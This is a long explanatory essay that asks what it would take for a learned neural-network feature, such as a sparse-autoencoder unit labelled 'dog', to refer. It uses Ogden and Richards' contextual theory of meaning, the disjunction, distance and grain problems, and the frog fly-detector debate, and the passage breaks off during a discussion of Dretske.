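# What a learned neural feature refers to: the contextual theory of reference and determinate content

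## What a feature is and what it would take for it to refer

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the program does well at a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies what the intermediate steps of the calculation are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, find quantities in these steps that rise for one class of inputs and stay near zero for the rest. They call such a quantity a feature and label it, for example, "dog head" or "Golden Gate Bridge".

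To label a feature "dog" is to claim that it refers to dogs, not only that its activation rises when the network is given pictures of dogs. Philosophers have long argued over what could make such a claim true of a word, a thought or a brain state. In *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards explained a sign's reference by the recurring contexts, mental and external, that link the sign to a thing. Later theories appealed to causes and biological functions. Whether any of these theories can justify the label "dog" over rival labels depends partly on what kind of thing a feature is.

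### From input to activations

A network receives only numbers. A photograph arrives as the brightness values of its pixels, and a text arrives as a sequence of word pieces, each of which the network converts into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Each neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the products. It then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons yields 512 activations for an input, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional activation space.

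The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron. Olah and colleagues describe neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and one that responds to dog heads. A feature can also be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons; a single neuron is the special case where one neuron has all the weight. The best-known evidence for directions comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand in for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as though one direction tracked gender and another royalty. Directions are also easy for a network to use. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neuron in the next layer can pick up a direction in one step because it computes a weighted sum.

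### Why researchers went beyond neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated classes of input. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that all three share and concluded that there was none. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

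A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it stored four features in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, which means that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Interference stays low as long as features seldom occur together.

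Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two features at right angles in two dimensions. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another way that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a single on-off neuron helps to predict the next token, and four mutually exclusive cues, A to D, each determine a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network gets A right and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, but the average loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic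 neuron.

Because of results like these, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build networks in which each neuron corresponds to a single feature, and instead separated the features after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently took the same approach. If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, then recovering the list is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning.

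### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes the activations x of some layer, computes a longer list f, and rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x ≈ W_d f + b_d

Here W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b_e and b_d are constant offsets. Each entry of f is the activation of one unit, and the matching column of W_d is that unit's direction. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of f, which favours rebuilding x accurately from a few active units. Shrinking f and stretching the columns of W_d to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, implementations often hold the columns to a standard length. Bricken and colleagues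 trained autoencoders of this type, with between 512 and 131,072 units, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

For example, a layer with two values, which may be negative, can store three features in directions 120 degrees apart, a geometry that Shi and colleagues discuss. Here dog lies along (1, 0), boat along (−0.5, 0.87) and piano along (−0.5, −0.87). The autoencoder has those directions as the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, and its offsets are zero. Every object that is present has strength 2.

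| In the picture | x | W_e x | f after ReLU | x rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| boat | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| dog and boat | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The layer's first value changes for all three objects, so it is polysemantic, while each autoencoder unit responds to only one. With one object present, ReLU removes the interference and the autoencoder recovers the object exactly. With two, their units activate at half the correct strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the picture from an empty one. The reconstruction in the last row is perfect even though every feature has vanished, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the units match the objects in the picture.

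In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand. Training produces numbered units, and a researcher later labels one of them "dog", usually after inspecting the inputs that activate it most. The label may describe those inputs well even if the rest of the network doesn't use the unit.

Steering tests whether the network uses a feature. The experimenter sets a unit's activation by hand, lets the later layers run, and observes how the output changes. In the example, raising the boat unit from 0 to 2 on a picture of a dog means adding 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) to the layer's values. That turns (2, 0) into (1, 1.73), the same values that a real picture of a dog and a boat produces, so the later layers process both cases identically. Bricken and colleagues point out that their autoencoder isn't trained on the downstream effects of its units, so those effects can serve as a separate check. Shi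 and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from statistical presence in the activations to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Successful steering supports a claim on the fifth level, but a higher rank doesn't by itself determine which label is correct. If raising a unit makes a language model write about dogs, the result fits the labels "dog", "the word 'dog'" and "pets" about equally well.

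### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the word "feature" causes trouble because researchers use it both for parts of a network and for properties of the input. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions: any function of the input, any property of the input that humans understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. All three define features in terms of the input. Olah and colleagues, however, write of weights that connect features, and weights can only connect things inside the network.

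Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the sense given at the outset, a feature is a vehicle, "dog" is its proposed content, and dogs are its proposed referents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* concludes that identifying the vehicle and determining its content are separate research questions. A researcher can know precisely which direction in which layer is the vehicle and still not know whether it represents dogs or "fluffy looking things".

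We can ask whether a state represents anything before asking what it represents. A thermometer's mercury varies with the temperature and a puddle's depth varies with the rain, but few people would say the puddle represents anything. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, hold that tracking something is usually not enough and that the state must also play the right role in its system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate three criteria from earlier work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. By these criteria, the dog feature's activation must carry information about whether a dog is present. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the task. The feature must also be able to misrepresent. If an experimenter copies the dog information into the activations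 for a picture without a dog, the network should become more likely to treat the picture as containing one.

A feature might pass all three tests without settling which label is correct, because whatever carries information about dogs also carries information about furry animals with snouts. Conversely, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that function-based theories of content explain what states represent within a system already organised to use them, but not how a system comes to be organised that way.

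### Why content needs the possibility of error

A feature that refers must be able to misrepresent, and carrying information is not enough for that. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that information, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, is factive, meaning that smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A state that only carried information in this sense could never be wrong. A label such as "dog", by contrast, sets a standard by which the feature is mistaken when it fires in response to a fox. If nothing could count as a mistake, "dog" would be shorthand for "whatever makes this number rise".

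Not everyone accepts this as a test of whether a state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But even without that criterion, anyone who labels a feature "dog" and calls its response to a fox an error has assumed a standard of correctness and needs to explain where it comes from.

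The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* considers a feature that represents horses but sometimes fires, wrongly, at a cow in the dark. In a table of activations, the feature will look polysemantic, because counting which inputs activate it can't distinguish an error from a second meaning. The dialogue adds that when people say an image classifier has mistaken a raccoon for a cat, they are usually applying their own standard, because they wanted a cat detector. A theory of content has to find a standard of error that doesn't come from an observer.

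### Three ways for "dog" to be the wrong label

Causal theories of content, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010), are the natural starting point. On these theories, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Applying this account to a feature raises three difficulties.

**The disjunction problem.** Suppose 1,000 photographs include 100 of dogs and 8 of foxes at dusk, and a feature is active on exactly those 108. A researcher who chose labels by fit alone would have to prefer "dog or fox at dusk" to "dog", which has eight exceptions. Under the preferred label, the feature has never been wrong. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1987, and it is the standard one to theories that determine content from causes or correlations. The problem also arises without error. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental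 Content* give the example of someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought is not about the question, and nobody has a false belief. A language model's features ordinarily have causes that differ from what they seem to be about, since text activates them and dogs never do so directly.

**The distance problem.** A dog activates the feature through a causal chain that runs from the animal through the light it reflects, the camera's sensor, the pixels and the earlier layers. The links nearer the feature are more reliably connected to its activation. In an ordinary image classifier, the pixels completely determine the activation, whether a dog, a statue or a printing error produced them. So if reliability determined content, the content would always be a pattern of pixels, and error would almost disappear again.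 Someone who wants the content to be "dog" needs a reason to choose the dog over nearer or more distant causes. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat this problem as separate from the disjunction problem, and they call the demand that one theory solve both "the hard problem".

**The grain problem.** Even if the foxes are gone and everyone agrees that the content lies out in the world, "dog", "dog-shaped thing" and "furry animal with a snout" may still fit every photograph in the collection. Olah and colleagues met a version of this problem in disputes over whether a neuron detects an object or a texture that correlates highly with the object. New inputs help up to a point. A plush toy separates "dog" from "dog-shaped thing", but if the feature fires at the toy, one must still decide whether the firing is an error or evidence of the feature's true content, which is the disjunction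 problem again. No photograph could separate "dog" from "domesticated descendant of wolves" if all and only dogs are such descendants.

The size an experimenter chooses for an autoencoder affects how fine-grained its features are. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) imagines a small autoencoder with units for "blue" and "square". A larger one has room for a unit devoted to blue squares, and the sparsity penalty favors using it. If the "blue" and "square" directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a blue square that activates each at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single unit along the diagonal can represent the same blue square with a penalty of about 1.41λ. For the same reason, units for kinds of dog may replace a "dog" unit.

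### What would count as determinate content

A feature has determinate content if the relevant facts support one assignment of content better than any other. Theories differ over whether those facts are what causes the activation, what later layers do with it, or how training shaped the feature. If two labels remain and fit all the relevant facts equally well, the content is indeterminate between them, and choosing the shorter label is a matter of convenience.

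Determinate content need not be narrow. One commenter on the dialogue about horses and cows suggests looking at the predictions that a state leads to. If an observer's "horse" state predicts brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means. If it leads to a confident prediction of a horse, and a torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. For the dog feature, the test would be whether the later layers treat the fox as a dog or divide their predictions between dog and fox. The proposal makes the disjunction problem tractable in some cases. It helps less with the distance problem, because a prediction about the next image or the next word could itself be about animals or only about pixels and text.

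Content can be determinate without being precise. The English word "dog" means dogs and not dog-shaped things, even though it has no sharp boundary among wolf-dog crosses. A feature might be vague in the same way, with middling activations for the crosses and no fact about which of them it ought to include. The label "dog" could still be right for that feature and "dog-shaped thing" wrong.

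## The dog and the dinner gong: the theory of Ogden and Richards

Ogden and Richards (1923), in *The Meaning of Meaning*, looked for a standard of error in the history of the person or animal doing the thinking. They asked what happens when someone thinks of a thing, and what connects the thought to it. Most earlier answers, in their view, relied on a relation that occurs nowhere else in nature. In one such answer, a man who believes that he is alive stands in a direct relation to a proposition, an entity outside space and time. Ogden and Richards thought this explained nothing, and wanted an account in ordinary causal terms that would cover both a philosopher's beliefs and a chicken's feeding habits.

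The book's best-known diagram is a triangle with a symbol (usually a word) at one corner, a thought at the second and the referent at the third. The line between symbol and referent is dotted because a word is connected to a thing only through a thought. McElvenny (2014), in *Ogden and Richards’ The Meaning of Meaning and early analytic philosophy*, notes that this idea goes back to Aristotle and the medieval Scholastics. Ogden and Richards still had to explain how the thought is connected to the referent. They do so using what they call contexts, a technical term that has little to do with the words surrounding a phrase on a page.

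### Traces of earlier experience

Someone who strikes a match and hears the scrape expects a flame only because earlier experiences with matches left a trace. Ogden and Richards call this trace an engram, a term they took from the biologist Richard Semon. Those experiences had several parts, including the scrape and the flame. Later, something similar to one part is enough to revive the trace of the whole, and whatever revives it is a sign.

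Their second example comes from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. One of his chickens seized a caterpillar with yellow and black stripes, found the taste offensive and rejected it. From then on the chicken left similar caterpillars alone. The sight alone now excited it in much the way that the whole first encounter of seeing, seizing and tasting had.

Ogden and Richards say that this holds whether or not the chicken imagines the taste. They keep mental images out of the theory, partly because some people may never have any. They also observe that someone who tries to picture a thing accepts or rejects the image that comes to mind, depending on whether it fits what he was thinking of. He must therefore have been thinking of the thing before the image came.

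Ogden and Richards take the statement that the expectation of a flame is directed to flame to mean that the expectation is similar, in certain respects, to thoughts that past flames caused. This resemblance makes it a thought of flame, so the expected flame, which hasn't happened yet and may never happen, doesn't have to cause it. They knew the definition would sound odd, because it comes close to saying that to think of A is to have a thought that A is causing.

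They also distrusted the word "cause" where it suggested that one event forces another to occur, so they stated the full theory in terms of groups of events that recur together instead of causes.

### The gong and two kinds of context

A dog in a far corner of the house, where it can't smell the food, hears the dinner gong and runs to the dining room. In the past the gong has come with a cluster of events: a savoury smell, a longing look at people eating, gifts of food and satisfaction. Ogden and Richards call such a recurring cluster an external context.

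A second group consists of the dog's present hearing of the gong, its past hearings, its past smells of dinner and the present mental process that sends it running. Ogden and Richards call this group a psychological context. Its members can be far apart in time, so it can link tonight's gong with dinners weeks ago. In their theory, interpreting the gong as a sign is just a matter of the present process belonging to such a context, with no further act of understanding.

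Ogden and Richards define a context as a set of things or events related in some way. Each member has a character, such as being a scrape or being a flame, and other sets with the same characters and relation occur "nearly uniformly". In the match example, the relation includes closeness in space and time, since a scrape in America and a flame in China don't make a context. The characters that define a context are its constitutive characters. Ogden and Richards warn that a name such as "being a flame" is shorthand for an elaborate set of properties. We don't expect every kind of scrape to produce a flame, and we would be surprised if a match burned like magnesium ribbon.

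Ogden and Richards explain "nearly uniformly" in terms of probability. The scrape and the flame form a context if a flame will probably follow a scrape, if a scrape probably came before a flame, or both. In the first case the context is determinative in respect of flame, or in modern notation, P(flame | scrape) is high. In the second case it is determinative in respect of scrape, and P(scrape | flame) is high. They set no figure for "high".

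Few real contexts have only two members. In an appendix, Ogden and Richards describe a machine that gives chocolate for a penny. We can treat the penny and the chocolate as a simple pair only as long as cocoa trees grow, copper keeps its density and someone inspects the machine regularly. Expectations also depend on background conditions, which are harder to list in psychology.

The appendix also states the theory in symbols. Let s be the present scrape and i the mental event that follows it. Let s₁, f₁, s₂, f₂ and so on be the earlier scrapes and flames, where each scrape has the character S and each flame the character F. Then i interprets s if two conditions hold:

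1. Events with the character S belong to contexts that are determinative in respect of F. In other words, scrapes probably bring flames.
2. The series s₁, f₁, s₂, f₂, …, s, i is itself a context that is determinative in respect of the character of i. Given that history and a new scrape, an event like i will probably follow.

When both hold, i is the belief that something with the character F will occur close to s.

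### How an expectation can be false

Suppose the match is damp and does not light. Other events follow the scrape, such as a cough or a passing car, and the theory has to explain why none of them makes the expectation true. Ogden and Richards answer that the expectation is true if some event completes the external context to which the scrape belongs, and false otherwise. The event that completes the context is the referent. They conclude that a theory of reference needs no separate theory of truth as correspondence with facts, because whatever settles the reference also settles its truth.

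On this theory, the dog is wrong if the gong sounds and no dinner follows, even if nobody is there to judge it, because past dinners determine what would have completed the context.

Under this rule, a belief can match an outcome by coincidence and still be false. In another of the book's examples, someone believes that there will be a flame and that he is in a powder factory. Together the two beliefs are signs for a third, that the end is at hand. Suppose one of the first two is false but the place explodes anyway, for some other reason. Ogden and Richards hold that his third belief is still false, although someone who heard him announce it might have formed a true one. Presumably the explosion does not complete the context that his own beliefs began.

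An expectation can be false without any fault in the thinker. Someone who strikes a dry-looking match may have good reason to expect a flame and still not get one, because the flame depends on a physical context. People loosely call this a mistake, but Ogden and Richards reserve the word "misinterpretation" for trouble in the psychological context, when a mind fails to use its experience properly. This typically happens when people are tired or asleep, and Ogden and Richards mention blood pressure as one outside influence that can interfere with a train of thought. A consideration is relevant if it helps to link the sign to the earlier external contexts, and irrelevant if it is present without doing so.

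### General ideas and scattered referents

An expected flame is a single event, but people also think of flames, or of green, in general. A listener has often heard the word "green" in the presence of green things, so hearing it now produces a certain process in the listener, the idea of green. Nothing in the listener's history links the word to one green thing rather than another. Ogden and Richards therefore say that the idea is "of" any sensation similar to certain sensations that accompanied the word in the past. The belief that there are green things is true if at least one exists.

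An idea this simple can't be false, because the things that gave rise to it are examples of it, so it always refers to something. Error is possible only when simple references are combined. If someone says "This is a book" and the object is a box, Ogden and Richards break the belief into a reference to any book, another to anything present now, another to anything that may be here, and so on. Each part has referents, but the belief is false because no single thing satisfies all the parts together. In another of their examples, a golfer cries "Nicely over!" when the ball hasn't moved. He is referring to his stroke, a flying piece of turf, a bunker and a ball. He has put these real things together in an arrangement they don't have, and the referent of his false belief is the scattered set of those things.

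The advantage of this analysis is that it does not require a ghostly flight of the ball for the golfer to be thinking about. But it depends on an account of how simple references combine, and Ogden and Richards admit that they have only the beginnings of one. References of the forms "p or q", "p and q" and "not p" must come from some interweaving of contexts, but how is still conjecture.

Ogden and Richards also tentatively suggest that a general belief, such as "All match-scrapes are followed by flames", grows out of particular expectations, provided that none of them has turned out false. The difference between "all" and "some" might come from experiences such as a child finding every finger sticky on some days and only a few on others.

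The treatment of "green" has a difficulty unrelated to combination. Suppose people have occasionally said "green" in front of a turquoise vase, so that the vase is among the things that accompanied the word. If the idea is of anything similar to those things, it is an idea of green or turquoise, and the speakers misled no one. Ogden and Richards write of "certain sensations", which leaves room to exclude the vase, but they give no rule for excluding it. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor pressed some sixty years later.

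### Flame, or flame or spark?

The same problem arises for the match, where numbers make it easier to see. Suppose someone has struck 100 matches. Eighty gave a flame, 15 gave only a spark and 5 gave nothing. Of the 80 flames, 50 were steady. The table lists several things the scrape might be a sign of and scores each by the proportion of scrapes it followed.

| What the scrape is a sign of | Scrapes that it followed | Score | If only a spark follows, the expectation is |
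|---|---|---|---|
| a steady flame | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | false |
| a flame | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | false |
| a flame or a spark | 95 of 100 | 0.95 | true |
| some event or other | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | true |

The definition of a context doesn't rule out the third row, and a footnote in the book explicitly allows a constitutive character to take the form "being either A or B or C". Such characters are hard to forbid, because "flame" already covers blue flames, yellow flames and flames that go out at once. Ogden and Richards supply the fourth row themselves when they remark that perfectly uniform contexts are easy to find if one takes characters as general as "being an event" and a relation as general as succession. Characters that are too specific make recurrence uncertain. Ogden and Richards describe this whole range but don't say where in it the content of an expectation lies.

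A threshold wouldn't help. Every flame is also a flame or a spark, so the wider character can never score lower than the narrower one. A threshold of 0.75 admits both, while a threshold of 0.90 admits "flame or spark" but excludes "flame", the label everyone would have chosen. The formal definition in the appendix has the same weakness, because it requires some character F that scrapes probably bring but doesn't require F to be the only one.

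A defender might demand uniformity in both directions. A scrape is always followed by some event or other, but the occurrence of some event is very poor evidence that a scrape came first. Ogden and Richards require only one direction, so this would amend their theory. Suppose that the same house also has 20 flames from a gas ring and 2 sparks from a faulty plug, with no match involved. Of the 100 flames, 80 followed a scrape, which gives "flame" a backward score of 0.80. Of the 117 flames and sparks, 95 followed a scrape, which gives "flame or spark" a score of 0.81, so it now scores higher in both directions. If the plug gave 60 sparks instead of 2, the second score would drop to 95 out of 175, or 0.54, and "flame" would have the higher backward score. What a person expects on striking a match would then depend on how often a faulty plug sparks.

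### Similar in which respects?

So far the test has used only the external context. The psychological context offers a better reason to prefer "flame", since an expectation is directed to whatever has caused mental processes like it. Suppose the person with the matches wants to light a candle. In the past, she moved the match to the wick when flames appeared and reached for another match when sparks appeared. Now she hears a scrape and starts to move the match towards the wick. Her present state resembles what flames have caused much more than what sparks have caused, so "flame" beats "flame or spark" despite its lower score. "Some event or other" is ruled out too, because events in general have never produced any one reaction in her.

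This repair explains how a state can be about flames even though a wider description fits the statistics better, and how a spark can count as a disappointment by the person's own standards. But it works only if we know which resemblances matter. The next table adds two more of her reactions and another thing that can burn a hand.

| Reaction | To past flames | To past sparks | To past jets of steam | Now, on hearing the scrape |
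|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves the match to the wick | yes | no | no | yes |
| narrows her eyes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| draws back her fingers | yes | no | yes | yes |

If all three reactions count, she expects a flame. If only the eyes count, she expects something bright, which could be a spark. If only the fingers count, she expects something hot, which could be steam.

Requiring an expectation to resemble the effects of a flame in every respect is too strict, because a person who sees a flame has a bright patch in her visual field and a person who merely expects one doesn't. Requiring resemblance in most respects is little better, because the count depends on how one divides them up. Drawing back the fingers could count as one reaction or five. Ogden and Richards write "in certain respects" when discussing the match and "sufficiently" when discussing the chicken, and they concede in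 a footnote that the necessary degree of likeness is a matter of dispute.

People can't settle what they themselves are thinking of, because, according to Ogden and Richards, someone can interpret a sign in respect of a character without knowing that the sign has it. Ogden and Richards prefer experiment to introspection. If one asks people to think of magenta and then shows them various colours, they write, one finds "as often as not" that the people had another colour in mind. Such a test can show that someone was thinking of purple, but it is less useful when he accepts two neighbouring shades. He may have been thinking of a range that includes both, or he may have been thinking of one and wrongly accepted the other, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

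The gong example raises the distance problem. The external context contains a smell, people eating and gifts of food, and Ogden and Richards say that one part of a context can be a sign of the rest. Suppose that over thirty dinners the smell came every time and the gifts came twenty times. If uniformity decides what the gong stands for, it stands for the smell, which scores 1.00 against 0.67 for the gifts. But the dog's hurry to be well placed suggests that the gong stands for the food. On an evening with a smell but no gifts, the dog is right if the gong stands for the smell and wrong if it stands for the food. Treating the dog's expectation as a compound would make it partly right, but we would then need to know the compound's parts.

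The referent shifts in a similar way in the match example. In the chapter on signs it is a flame, but in the appendix it is a flaring sensation inside the person, which a further context links to the outer stimulus. Ogden and Richards would probably reply that the chain has several levels and that a careful speaker says which one is meant. They treat a coin that looks elliptical when held at an angle in this way. They say that only changes in the eye are given directly, and that beyond those one can equally be said to see the coin or a cross-section of the cone of space between the coin and the eye. Spelling out the levels removes the paradox of a coin that is both round and elliptical. But applied to the distance problem, this reply accepts every level as a referent, and a dog can't specify which one it has in mind.

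The book also illustrates the grain problem. A missionary in the Congo tapped a table with his finger and asked five or six boys what it was called. He got five different words and congratulated himself on the richness of the language. He later learned that one boy had given the word for tapping, another the word for the material, a third the word for hardness and a fourth the word for whatever covered the table. Only the fifth had named the table. Ogden and Richards use the story to criticize people who wrongly think they have asked a definite question. It applies equally to a theory that derives a sign's content from what has accompanied it, since tapping, wood, hardness and table were all present together. More occasions would help, because a word for hardness will also turn up near stones, and a word for tables will turn up near tables that nobody taps.

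Ogden and Richards have an answer for cases where no further occasion could separate two descriptions. They don't believe that characters exist as entities in their own right. They argue that a term such as "character" stands only for the individual things to which the supposed character would apply. If every dog is a domesticated descendant of wolves and every such descendant is a dog, then on this view the two descriptions don't offer rival contents. That would shrink the grain problem considerably, but it would also imply that no one could have one of the ideas without the other. It doesn't help with "flame" and "flame or spark", which apply to different events.

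### What the first readers made of it

Some of the leading philosophers of the time reviewed the book. Dewey (1924), the American pragmatist, called it significant and thought it fell only a little short of first-class importance. According to Dale (1996), Bertrand Russell reviewed it twice, F. P. Ramsey reviewed it for the journal *Mind*, and Ludwig Wittgenstein read at least parts of it and wrote to Ogden with his opinion.

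McElvenny reports that Russell, in his 1923 review, called the book "undoubtedly important and valuable" but could not decide whether it achieved what it claimed. He suspected Ogden and Richards of believing that every question would be easy once they had cleared away the obscurities of metaphysicians. He also found their account of thoughts too indefinite. They said that a thought directs attention to its referent, but he wanted to know more exactly what such a thought consists of. His complaint is close to the problem with "certain respects".

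In his second review, in 1926, Russell summed up the difference roughly by calling theirs a causal theory of meaning and his own an effect theory. He had set out his view in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Griffin (2020), in *Russell's Use Theory of Meaning*, reads that book's account of understanding an utterance as a theory of meaning as use. McElvenny gives two of Russell's examples. A shout of warning about a car makes the hearer jump out of the way, just as the sight of the car would. A bear that has had to stand on a hot floor while music played will later dance to the music on a cold floor, so for the bear the music means the hot floor. In both examples the sign has its meaning because it produces the effects the thing itself would.

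Ogden and Richards answered Russell in their footnotes. He had written of the "appropriateness" of a sign's effects, and they found the word obscure. They also objected that effects can vary while meaning stays the same. For instance, if two people expect a fire, one may run towards it and the other away. They claimed that their own theory explained what makes an effect appropriate. When Russell conceded in 1926 that images should not be used to explain meaning, they recorded the concession in a later note.

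Their objection to effects has force, but it also applies to part of their own theory, since the only sign that the chicken has interpreted the caterpillar is that the chicken doesn't seize it. A theory that starts from what caused states like this one and a theory that starts from what this state does both have to say which similarities matter. For the woman with the candle, an effect theory would pick out the movement towards the wick as readily as the causal theory did, and would face the same question about her eyes and fingers.

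They had a stronger case against the American psychologist E. B. Holt, who held that a thought is a specific response to an object. In Holt's example, a boy who goes fishing is responding to the fish in the pond, and the fish is the content of his thought. Holt could say of hallucinations only that the body adjusts to absent things as if they were there. Ogden and Richards pointed out that their theory explained specific response in both mistaken and successful behaviour. If the pond is empty, the boy can still be thinking of fish because of his past experience.

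In his 1924 review, Ramsey identified the analysis of reference in terms of causal relations as the book's main original idea. He complained that Ogden and Richards did not see that there were logical problems, and that they proposed to replace philosophy with psychology and a "science of symbolism". The match example illustrates his complaint. Expecting a flame or a spark is a different state of mind from expecting a flame, and a spark does not disappoint someone in the first state. A theory that could explain what gives a thought the form "p or q" might use that difference to avoid treating an ordinary expectation of a flame as an expectation of a flame or a spark. Ogden and Richards had left this part of their theory to conjecture. In the preface to their second edition, dated June 1926, they reported that they had found no need to change their position.

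Ogden and Richards often say that a thought is "adapted to" its referent, but they ask the reader to set aside the phrase's purposive and biological associations and treat it as shorthand for a link through contexts. Those associations could have helped in the chicken's case, because they suggest which respects of similarity matter. If chickens avoid striped caterpillars because eating them does harm, then whether a caterpillar is harmful like the first one matters more than whether it is the same length or sits on the same kind of leaf. Theories that explain content by biological function take up this suggestion.

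## The frog's fly detector: what later theories of content add

Philosophers who explain content by biological function often test their theories on a frog catching flies. The frog's ability to detect flies is innate, so they can't appeal to the frog's own past experience, as Ogden and Richards did to the dog's past dinners. They look instead to the frog's ancestors, to what the frog would do in other circumstances, or to how the rest of its nervous system uses what the eye detects.

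### What the cells in the eye respond to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. They laid each frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth to keep it still, and placed a grey metal hemisphere 14 inches across around one eye. They attached small objects to magnets inside the hemisphere and moved them with a larger magnet outside. Earlier experimenters had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the eye detects particular patterns and that spots of light might never reveal which ones.

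They found four main groups of fibres. One group responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth, which they named net convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects. Each fibre covers a patch of the visual field. A fibre with a patch about 7 degrees wide didn't respond when a dark square 8 degrees wide crossed it edge first, but responded well when the square crossed corner first. The fibres responded most strongly to objects about half as wide as the patch. They responded better to jerky movement than to smooth movement, and almost not at all to objects lighter than the background.

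In one test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's-eye view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

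They also described how frogs in general feed. A frog will starve among motionless food, but it leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of meat on a string. But the frogs in the experiment lay still, so the recordings don't show that activity in a convexity detector makes a frog snap. The published recordings also used black disks, squares and strips, not living flies.

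Philosophers usually simplify all this to a single inner state, which Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, calls R. Small dark moving things cause R, and R causes the tongue to shoot out. The main candidates for R's content are a fly, food, a small dark moving thing and a certain pattern on the retina. They differ over when R is mistaken:

| If R means | An edible beetle sets it off | A lead pellet sets it off | A trick of the light sets it off |
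|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | false | false | false |
| food | true | false | false |
| a small dark moving thing | true | true | false |
| a pattern on the retina | true | true | true |

The frog's fly detector raises the same three problems as the dog feature. If pellets as well as flies cause R, R might mean "fly or pellet", which is the disjunction problem. R might also refer either to the moving thing or to the pattern on the retina, which is the distance problem. The grain problem is clearest if we suppose, as Fodor did in 1990, that all the flies in the frog's pond, and nothing else there, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have helped the frog equally, so its history alone would not seem to settle whether R means "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

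### Dretske: what R is supposed to indicate

Dretske first tried to explain content using information alone. In 1981 he held that a state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a dog is 1. To allow for error, he distinguished a learning period, in which a teacher corrects the pupil, from the time after it. He took the state's content to be the information it carried during the learning period. If a fox later triggers the state, the pupil mistakes the fox for a dog.

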